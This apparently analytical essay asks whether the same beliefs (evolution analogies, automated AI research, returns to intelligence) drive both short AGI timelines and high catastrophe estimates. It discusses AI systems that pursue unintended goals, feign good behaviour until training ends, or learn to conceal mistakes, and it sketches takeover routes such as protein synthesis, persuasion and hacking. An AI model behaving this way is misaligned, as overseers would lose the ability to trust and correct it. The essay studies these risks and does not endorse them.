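People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it to be dangerous often appeal to human evolution. The argument for early AGI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The argument for danger is that evolution selected for reproduction and still produced people who use contraception. If both arguments rest on one premise, belief in that premise could lead to both short timelines and high risk estimates.

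### Intelligence from a blind search

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution to early AI. The argument from problem difficulty holds that since evolution produced human intelligence blindly, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it before long. This relies on some optimism about engineers, which has to come from other evidence. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search by generating many programs, keeping the best and varying them.

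Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search. They put the number of neurons in all the animals alive at any time at about 10²⁵, and imagined simulating a billion years of them in one year. That would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. (Multiplying their inputs gives about 10³⁴ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations a second. Ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would have multiplied their speed by about 10¹⁵, which is not enough.

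Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since a lot of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nobody knew whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that the reduction would be enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed.

Both arguments also assume that natural selection didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an observation selection effect weakens the evidence from its success on Earth. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

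How much this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more such observers exist, so human existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who do exist. All of those observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so human evolution alone is no evidence either way.

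Someone who prefers the self-sampling assumption can still look for evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. Going from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain therefore probably doesn't require extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, so octopuses and humans would both have benefited from any luck involved in that step.

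The timing of human evolution gives further evidence about how many improbable steps it took. Suppose intelligence requires several steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, they fall at roughly random times within the habitable period. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's, and the chance that *n* such steps all finish that early is about 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps but only 1% for twenty, so a long chain of flukes is unlikely. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it.

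The objection from observation selection effects mattered more in 2012, when evolution was some of the best evidence that anyone could build a generally intelligent machine. Today people can look at AI systems that prove major theorems, so someone who first hears the objection now has little reason to lengthen their timeline.

### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra used evolution to help forecast a date. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It did so from several biological quantities, which Cotra called anchors. The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a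 tiny worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second per animal = 10⁴¹ operations

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Epoch AI also reports Cotra's figure as 10⁴¹. A later estimate, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, used the energy that organisms consume to calculate an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰.

Sempere objects that brains respond to their surroundings, so repeating evolution would also mean simulating a world. This could add a trivial or enormous amount of computation, depending largely on how many animals share each simulated world. A game like *Minecraft* needs around 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, as many as Cotra's estimate includes for 50 million nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested that a simple artificial environment might work better than a copy of nature, because engineers could design it to reward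 abstract reasoning.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls it very conservative, because machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection. The lifetime anchor, at the other extreme, starts from the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra's median for it was about 10²⁸ operations, smaller than the evolution anchor's by a factor of 10¹³. Cotra combined all the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a median arrival date of 2052.

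Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method of predicting when AI will arrive from the computation that nature used. The paper begins with an imaginary argument against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thinks that the computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, so the amount that nature used is almost no help in predicting the date. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, because researchers would probably find a new way to build AI before the old one succeeded.

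So far nobody has needed a new method on that scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast date for AGI was about twenty years too late, mainly because the forecast underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra's numbers implied that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

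The same correction changes what the evolution anchor implies. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, which is 10¹⁸ times less than the anchor. Closing that gap takes 32 years at 3.6 times a year, and less than 18 years at 10.7 times a year, which gives a date of about 2038. Spending can't keep growing that fast for so long, so the real date would be later. But someone who thinks engineers must match all of evolution still doesn't have to expect AGI to be centuries away.

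### How selection can produce other goals

Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument about goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well on some measure. If the task is complex enough, the search may find a network that makes its own plans, and its goal may differ from the measure the developers used. They illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism leaves in later generations, but it produced humans, who plan for food, sex, affection and status.

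Such substitutes are easier to find and quicker to use. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its number of descendants before deciding whether to avoid stubbing it again, whereas pain gives the child an immediate reason to avoid it. For most of human history, wanting sex led to children often enough that there was no selection pressure for a more precise desire. Contraception then let people satisfy that desire without having children.

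Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a claim about timing in a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn". He argued that abilities humans had evolved for one way of life suddenly worked almost everywhere, but the link between their desires and fitness didn't extend as well. Soares expects something similar in AI. Failed plans would correct an AI's wrong beliefs about physics in any new situation, but nothing similar would correct goals that differ from what its developers wanted. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems could then fail just as the AI becomes most dangerous.

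In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that the results of selection are hard to predict. Selection for finding energy-rich food gave people a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection favoured would have been unlikely to predict that. They conclude that developers can't predict what a powerful AI would want by looking at what they trained it to do.

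### What Pope and Belrose object to

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that this comparison matches up the wrong things. Pope divides any learning system into three levels:

| | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights (the network's adjustable numbers) |
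| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Natural selection changes the genome, but a person's skills and most of their values form during their lifetime, in connections between neurons that parents don't pass on genetically. AI training directly changes the weights, which contain the AI's skills and values.

This changes the meaning of Yudkowsky's favourite example, ice cream. In the usual account, evolution trained humans to want honey and cooked gazelle, but in the modern world they wanted ice cream instead, much as a trained AI might go wrong once deployed. Pope replies that modern people are newly trained systems. Each child is born with circuits that reward sugar and fat, eats ice cream, gets the reward and learns to want more. Systems with the same design but different training naturally end up with different tastes. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't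 reward AIs for bad actions.

Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them desire it. An AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values before its training ends.

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose argue that developers also have far finer control than natural selection did. Natural selection could shape brains only through how many offspring their owners left. Developers can read and change every number in a network and test the network in thousands of staged situations, and training adjusts each number in the direction that improves the score.

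In a separate 2023 response to the sharp left turn, Pope argued that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, which was much faster than waiting for genes to change. AI training already stores what it learns in the network, so in Pope's view AI has no comparable slow process to escape.

### Replies

Pope explains why early humans didn't aim at genetic fitness, but people today understand the concept and hardly any have adopted it as a goal, a point Soares relies on heavily. Pope can answer that evolution fixed the reward circuits long before anyone had the concept, whereas developers can go on rewarding an AI after it has learned what people value. But rewards strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so a model that earns approval by concealing a mistake becomes better at concealing mistakes. Pope admits that avoiding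 bad rewards isn't easy, partly because developers often use a second network to assign rewards and don't know exactly which behaviour it rewards.

The three levels also leave open what happens if an AI keeps learning after its developers finish training it. Training would then have produced a learner, as evolution did, and the AI's later experience could change its goals without supervision. The comparison with evolution is therefore stronger for a model that learns on the job for years than for one whose weights stay fixed. Pope expects this kind of learning to improve gradually within current methods, which would give developers time to extend their supervision to it.

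The comparison with evolution may even lead people to underestimate one danger. Hubinger and colleagues worry about an AI that understands that training will change its goals, and so behaves well until training ends. Human evolution has no parallel to this, because our ancestors never pretended to care about fitness in order to keep their real desires.

Given these objections and replies, the human case is modest evidence that strong training pressure usually gives capable minds stray goals. Anyone who ends up nearly certain of this must have other reasons. Suppose someone is 50% sure of the claim before considering the human case. If the human outcome was twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, they should now be 67% sure. If Pope is right that the human outcome was to be expected either way, they should stay at 50%.

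### Whether the two uses stand or fall together

Both arguments assume that AI training resembles natural selection. The argument for short timelines only requires engineers to search for intelligence at least as well as a blind process did, so any advantage they have over natural selection strengthens it. Those same advantages weaken the argument that AI will develop unintended goals, because it requires training to fail in the same way natural selection did.

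| Objection | Effect on the argument for early AGI | Effect on the argument for stray goals |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence may have been a fluke | Weakens it | None |
| Repeating evolution takes too much computation | Weakens it if engineers have to repeat the search | None |
| Selection shaped genomes, not learned values | None, or strengthens it | Weakens it |
| Engineers can aim, check and correct | Strengthens it | Weakens it |
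| Training and selection are too different to compare | Weakens it | Weakens it |

Pope's objection can shorten a timeline because it implies that training should be compared with a human lifetime rather than with all of evolution. If researchers already have a learning process as good as the one evolution found, the lifetime anchor applies, and it is 10¹³ times smaller than the evolution anchor.

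Pessimists can also raise the objection in the last row. Pope quotes an old argument by Yudkowsky that building something to resemble the brain in one respect is no reason to expect it to resemble the brain in every other. Yudkowsky was explaining why he didn't expect neural networks to become intelligent just because brains are networks. The same caution applies to expecting them to have stray goals just because humans do.

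Believing that training closely resembles natural selection could lengthen someone's AGI timeline while raising their estimate of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early AGI has a 20% chance if the resemblance is close, because engineers must then repeat much of evolution's search, and a 60% chance if it is loose. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if the resemblance is close and 15% if it is loose, regardless of when AGI arrives. Someone 80% sure that the resemblance is close would put early AGI at 28% and catastrophe at 35%, while someone only 20% sure would put them at 52% and 20%.

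In practice, people accept one use of evolution and reject the other. Yudkowsky dismisses evolution as a guide to when AGI will arrive but makes it his central example of how goals go wrong. Pope thinks evolution reveals roughly nothing about how hard it is to give AIs good goals, yet he is optimistic that today's methods can lead to AGI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Cotra's report, took evolution seriously as a guide to timelines without concluding that AGI was very near or catastrophe very likely. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge puts the foundation's views around 2020 at a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin.

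## Does expecting AI to automate AI research drive both?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces most of his disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo to how likely AI is to greatly speed up AI research when companies have a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of human-made data. Better AIs would use those resources more efficiently to do AI research, which would produce still better AIs, perhaps until ten years of progress took six months. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

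The belief that AI will automate AI research differs from the ideas that intelligence is simple or that training resembles evolution, because the feedback loop would be a cause of danger as well as a reason to expect it. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, powerful AI arrives sooner and people have less time to react once it does.

### How the loop works

"Software" here means everything that determines how much AI a company gets out of a given set of chips. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much, for example by running twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before, but it also lets the same chips run more researchers to look for the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked whether the extra researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty,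 so that progress would speed up even if nobody made more chips.

The answer depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research that anyone has done so far. To double software once, researchers must multiply that total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If research effort grows in step with software, twice as many researchers do this work, which halves the time:

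time for one doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 40 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |

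With r = 2, doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings would take only about 41 months (12 ÷ 0.293). Software can't keep doubling forever, so r would have to fall at some point. Without the feedback, the number of researchers would stay the same and progress would slow down even in the first row. Each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last with r = 2, and four times as long with r = 0.5.

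Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning r in the formula could be above 1. They base this on how past research effort has improved algorithms. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in that conclusion.

Small errors in r matter a lot when r is near 1. Ten doublings take a little over six years if r is 1.2, but about 25 years if it is 0.8. Measuring r that precisely is hard because companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and collected better data at the same time. If better data produced most of the past gains, as Patel and Han's experiments on small models suggest, the loop also depends on AIs supplying better data.

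### Chips, training runs and judgement

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The main objection is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed, a company with twice as many AI researchers could think of twice as many experiments but might not be able to run them all.

Suppose that when software doubles, useful research effort grows by a factor of 2^a, where a is 1 if there is no bottleneck and 0 if chips limit everything. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r × a is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, every doubling takes 12 months, the same as with r = 1 and no bottleneck. Someone can therefore accept a high value of r and still not expect an explosion if they think chips will limit research enough.

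Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computation needed for experiments. If each test needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests, which pushes a back towards 1. This works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Researchers can see the value of some improvements only in very large training runs, and a company can't run many of those at once.

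Training time is a second limit. With r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the seventh six weeks, but training a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think companies could overcome this limit too, because more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs.

Any work that still needs people is a third limit. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up. Even if AIs did their share instantly, this would be possible only if people working at today's pace did no more than a twentieth of the research. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether AIs can do the last few percent, which may include choosing research directions and judging unclear results.

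Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a machine that only proves theorems gives them part of what they want. AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works, and they can check that by experiment. Patel gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available. A tireless system that connects known ideas might find many such improvements.

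### What researchers have measured so far

The most direct evidence that a loop has started is METR's estimate, made after three months working inside Anthropic, that AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress on well-scoped tasks. Outsiders can't check much of this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

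Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. If those tasks had taken no time and people had done everything else at the old pace, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). So if the pace did double, AI must also have helped a lot with work that people still led, or taken the lead on much more of the work by October.

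A small experiment gives some idea of how much a better model helps. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot, and the speed of a script is unusually easy to check.

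METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That would raise the horizon's annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

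The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which the data couldn't show.

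A strong feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so could larger training runs and better data. The same is true of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Neither trend gives a value for r, which concerns how much improvement companies get for each unit of research.

Models do much worse on less clearly defined work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

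Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads the horizon chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers, but a smaller one for Patel's argument, which requires AI to be good only at the parts of research that a company can test.

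Forecasters have also been too cautious about AI's abilities in this area. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed a round of its LEAP expert panel around the possibility that AI-driven research leads to an intelligence explosion. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years early.

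The jump was less dramatic than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) expected at least 60% by 2030. Still, anyone who doubted automated research because of the panel's median forecasts should now doubt it less. The jump doesn't affect doubts about chips or diminishing returns, because a programming test measures neither.

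### How the loop creates danger

Suppose that people need six months to notice that an AI has learned the wrong goal, work out why and fix it. If r is 1, software improves by half a doubling in that time. If r is 2, all the doublings after the sixth take only about five months together. The systems people were trying to correct would then be long out of date, and their successors might have inherited the fault.

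Faster research could also help with safety, since the same AIs could work on ways to control their successors. In the interview with Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has more than a 50% chance of working, and so hopes the AIs will solve the problem during the explosion. But people would have to judge that work quickly, and it is harder to check whether a system is trustworthy than whether it trains efficiently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

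The loop therefore affects risk in two ways. It brings AGI forward, which leaves fewer years to prepare, and it gives people less time to correct mistakes after AGI arrives. An invented example separates the two effects. If the loop is strong, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 35% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. If the loop is weak, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and the risks are 15% and 10%.

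| | 80% sure the loop is strong | 20% sure the loop is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AGI | 70% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 29.5% | 16% |
| Risk if a chip shortage makes AGI late but leaves the loop alone | 26% | 14% |
| Risk if governments keep the loop weak | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The two people's risk estimates differ by 13.5 points. Early arrival accounts for only 1.5 points, and the rest comes from how fast AI advances afterwards. Although nobody can change whether intelligence is simple, governments and companies can limit how fast AI improves AI, which in this example would remove most of the danger that the more worried person sees. A researcher who controlled for belief in the loop could miss this, because they would find a small direct effect of timelines and might conclude that the link is mostly shared belief, with little anyone could do about it.

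Christiano similarly wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

Disagreement about the loop explains only part of the difference between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's risk estimates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both put the risk at 40% if an explosion happens before 2029 and 10% if it doesn't. Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion would then give a risk of 16%, and a 50% chance, slightly below Kokotajlo's, would give 25%. Patel says Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrects this, predicting that people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Even that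 is a much higher risk than 25%, so Kokotajlo must also think an explosion is more dangerous than the example assumes.

### Why a slower takeoff can mean an earlier arrival

Christiano has long argued that a slow takeoff can bring AGI sooner, though people often assume it goes with a late arrival. If AI improves gradually, there will be useful but imperfect systems for years before AGI. They will speed up research and earn money that pays for more of it, so AGI will come sooner than if AI were of little use until the last step.

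Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research at today's pace. If AI gives no help until then, AGI takes ten years. If progress is gradual, AI can speed up research along the way. Research might go at today's pace for two years, at twice that pace for two more and at four times that pace for a fifth. That adds up to ten years of research (2 + 4 + 4) in five years.

People would also have five years of experience with increasingly capable systems, and the change after AGI would be less of a shock. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could therefore have a shorter timeline and a lower conditional risk than someone who expects a sudden one. Byrnes fits this pattern. He expects a sudden jump even without self-improving AI, and he gives later dates and a higher risk estimate than most of the field.

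Other beliefs about takeoff link short timelines with high estimates of catastrophe. If AGI needs far more computation than today's systems, it will probably come later, and companies will probably make the final advances toward it more slowly. A high value of r also links them, because a strong feedback loop speeds up research both before and after AI reaches human level. A person who expects AI to help early could agree with Christiano about the years before AGI and still expect an explosion afterwards.

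These effects could largely cancel out in a survey. That may be why Heninger found no correlation between machine learning researchers' timelines and their views of takeoff, though careless answers would produce the same result. Telling the two explanations apart would require a survey with separate questions about how much AI will speed up research before and after AGI arrives.

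## Do beliefs about how much intelligence can achieve drive both?

A software feedback loop might make AI far more intelligent than people within months, but the danger would depend on what the extra intelligence could do. Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve in the world for each increase in its cognitive ability. Two people who agree on how well an AI will score on every test can still disagree about whether it could take over a country.

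In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes two steps. A bigger or better-organised brain thinks better, and better thinking then benefits its owner, which in evolution means having more descendants. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person alive, had only one child. For AI, the first step is from computing power and algorithms to ability. Returns to intelligence concern the second step, from ability to results in the world.

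AGI could therefore arrive and change very little. Yudkowsky describes such a scenario, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle" and thinks unlikely. Engineers build an AI as able as von Neumann, but scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If every tenfold increase in copies adds as much as the first copy produced, a million copies do the work of seven. Hiring people remains cheaper than using the AI.

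### Why humans dominate other animals

Yudkowsky's case for high returns starts with the comparison between humans and chimpanzees that he used against Hanson. A modest change in brain design put humans in charge of the planet and left chimpanzees dependent on human goodwill. An AI at least as different from humans as humans are from chimpanzees should then win any conflict with humans.

Greater numbers would not save the weaker side. Even ten thousand chimpanzees can't replace one human researcher. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky guesses that adding more minds helps least, making minds larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. Companies today can only hire more people, so economic history contains no examples of larger, faster or better-designed minds.

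Yudkowsky also argues from the energy brains use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's total. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, evolution could have kept the same amount of thinking and shrunk the brain. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. This shows only that the returns to extra thinking had not run out by then. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and he accepts that the pressure for bigger brains may have eased recently.

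Perhaps, though, humans dominate because they can talk and write. A species gains enormously when it crosses the threshold where knowledge accumulates across generations, but it can cross that threshold only once. On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of how large the gap between humans and a cleverer machine would be. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only just over the threshold. They pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas AIs could copy a skill outright or run a thousand identical Einsteins. He concedes that the first 1% of sharing might matter more than the other 99%, but asks why, if writing was a one-time gain, the printing press seems to have brought an even larger one. The single case of humans can't settle this, so it makes high returns to intelligence plausible without showing how high they are.

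### Routes that nobody foresaw

People who expect high returns usually also believe that a strong search for ways to reach a goal will find ones nobody thought of. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a small example in 2002. They used an evolutionary search to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design that scored well was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on instead of generating its own.

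The search found this trick by testing designs on real hardware, and would not have found it in a simulation that left out the nearby computers. The example supports both sides, because it shows that a search can exploit facts its designers never considered but may need contact with the physical world to do so.

Yudkowsky thinks unknown possibilities favour the more intelligent side. New physics could bring bad news, as the speed-of-light limit did, as well as good, but he argues that an intelligent agent ignores the bad options and uses the good ones. He admits that an argument nobody could ever defeat is suspicious, and says his case is meant to stand without this one.

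In Yudkowsky's more specific scenario, an AI learns to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction step in 2020, but no molecular factories followed. AlphaFold has no plans of its own, and designing a working machine is harder than predicting a shape. Still, Yudkowsky treated prediction as a route to great physical power, and largely solving it left most of the work undone.

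### Limits outside the mind

The philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and questions what would follow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) mostly argues against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, but several of its arguments apply equally to what AI could achieve in other areas.

One limit on what intelligence can achieve is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Adding intelligence to such a field yields less than it once did because the easy discoveries have already been made.

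Another belief concerns bottlenecks, which can slow other work just as they can slow AI research. If nine-tenths of the time in a drug project goes to thinking and a tenth to waiting to see what happens to patients, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies limit how many of those they allow.

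Chaos sets a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every two days, forecasting twenty days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate (2¹⁰), which better reasoning can't supply.

Thorstad also cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

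But steady gains can still be decisive in a contest. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning, while steady gains in weather prediction only add a few days of warning. So the evidence for low returns to intelligence is much stronger for understanding nature than for beating an opponent, and a takeover would involve both.

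An agent can also get around a limit on prediction. A general who can't forecast next month's weather can prepare a plan that works in rain or sun. Yudkowsky compares a capable agent to a friend driving someone to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict the destination.

The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor care about most are outside the AI, in the permissions, experiments and physical resources it would need. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that an AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design. It also says that the limits *should* lie outside the system, so some of them hold only while people keep them in place. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) is more guarded, and defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity.

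### Forecasting and persuasion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at many others, so more intelligence would add little. They call the remaining error irreducible because it comes from the randomness of events. For example, they expect that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also expect little improvement over trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

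Both abilities would matter in a takeover, and researchers have since tested both. In an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025, people took a quiz for money while either a person paid for success or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer their answers. Claude got more people to follow its advice, whether it was steering them towards right or wrong answers, and those it steered wrong earned less.

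This counts against the prediction, though not heavily. The sums were small, the human persuaders were not professionals, and the people who lost money didn't know they were acting against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to earlier persuasion tests partly because the subjects had so little to lose (in one, a £20 bonus). Persuading a security officer to hand over a password, when doing so could end their career, is much harder.

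In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, with error scores of 0.081 and 0.101 in the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Matching superforecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict only that AI won't pull far ahead. If most of the remaining error is irreducible, the models' scores should level off near the superforecasters'. Continued improvement at the same rate would mean that forecasts can be more accurate than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

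*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that the two predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. The evidence on persuasion supports this claim better than the 2025 forecasting scores do.

Low ceilings in those two tasks would not show that returns to intelligence are low everywhere. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that mathematicians working without AI were not close to a limit. In mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check the answer without waiting for an experiment. An AI that wanted power might get it with superhuman ability in a few such areas, perhaps breaking into computers or designing weapons, even if it predicted elections no better than a good human forecaster.

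Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI should be compared with people who have AI helping them. That is reasonable as long as the helping AI works in those people's interest, which is part of what the two camps dispute.

### From returns to risk

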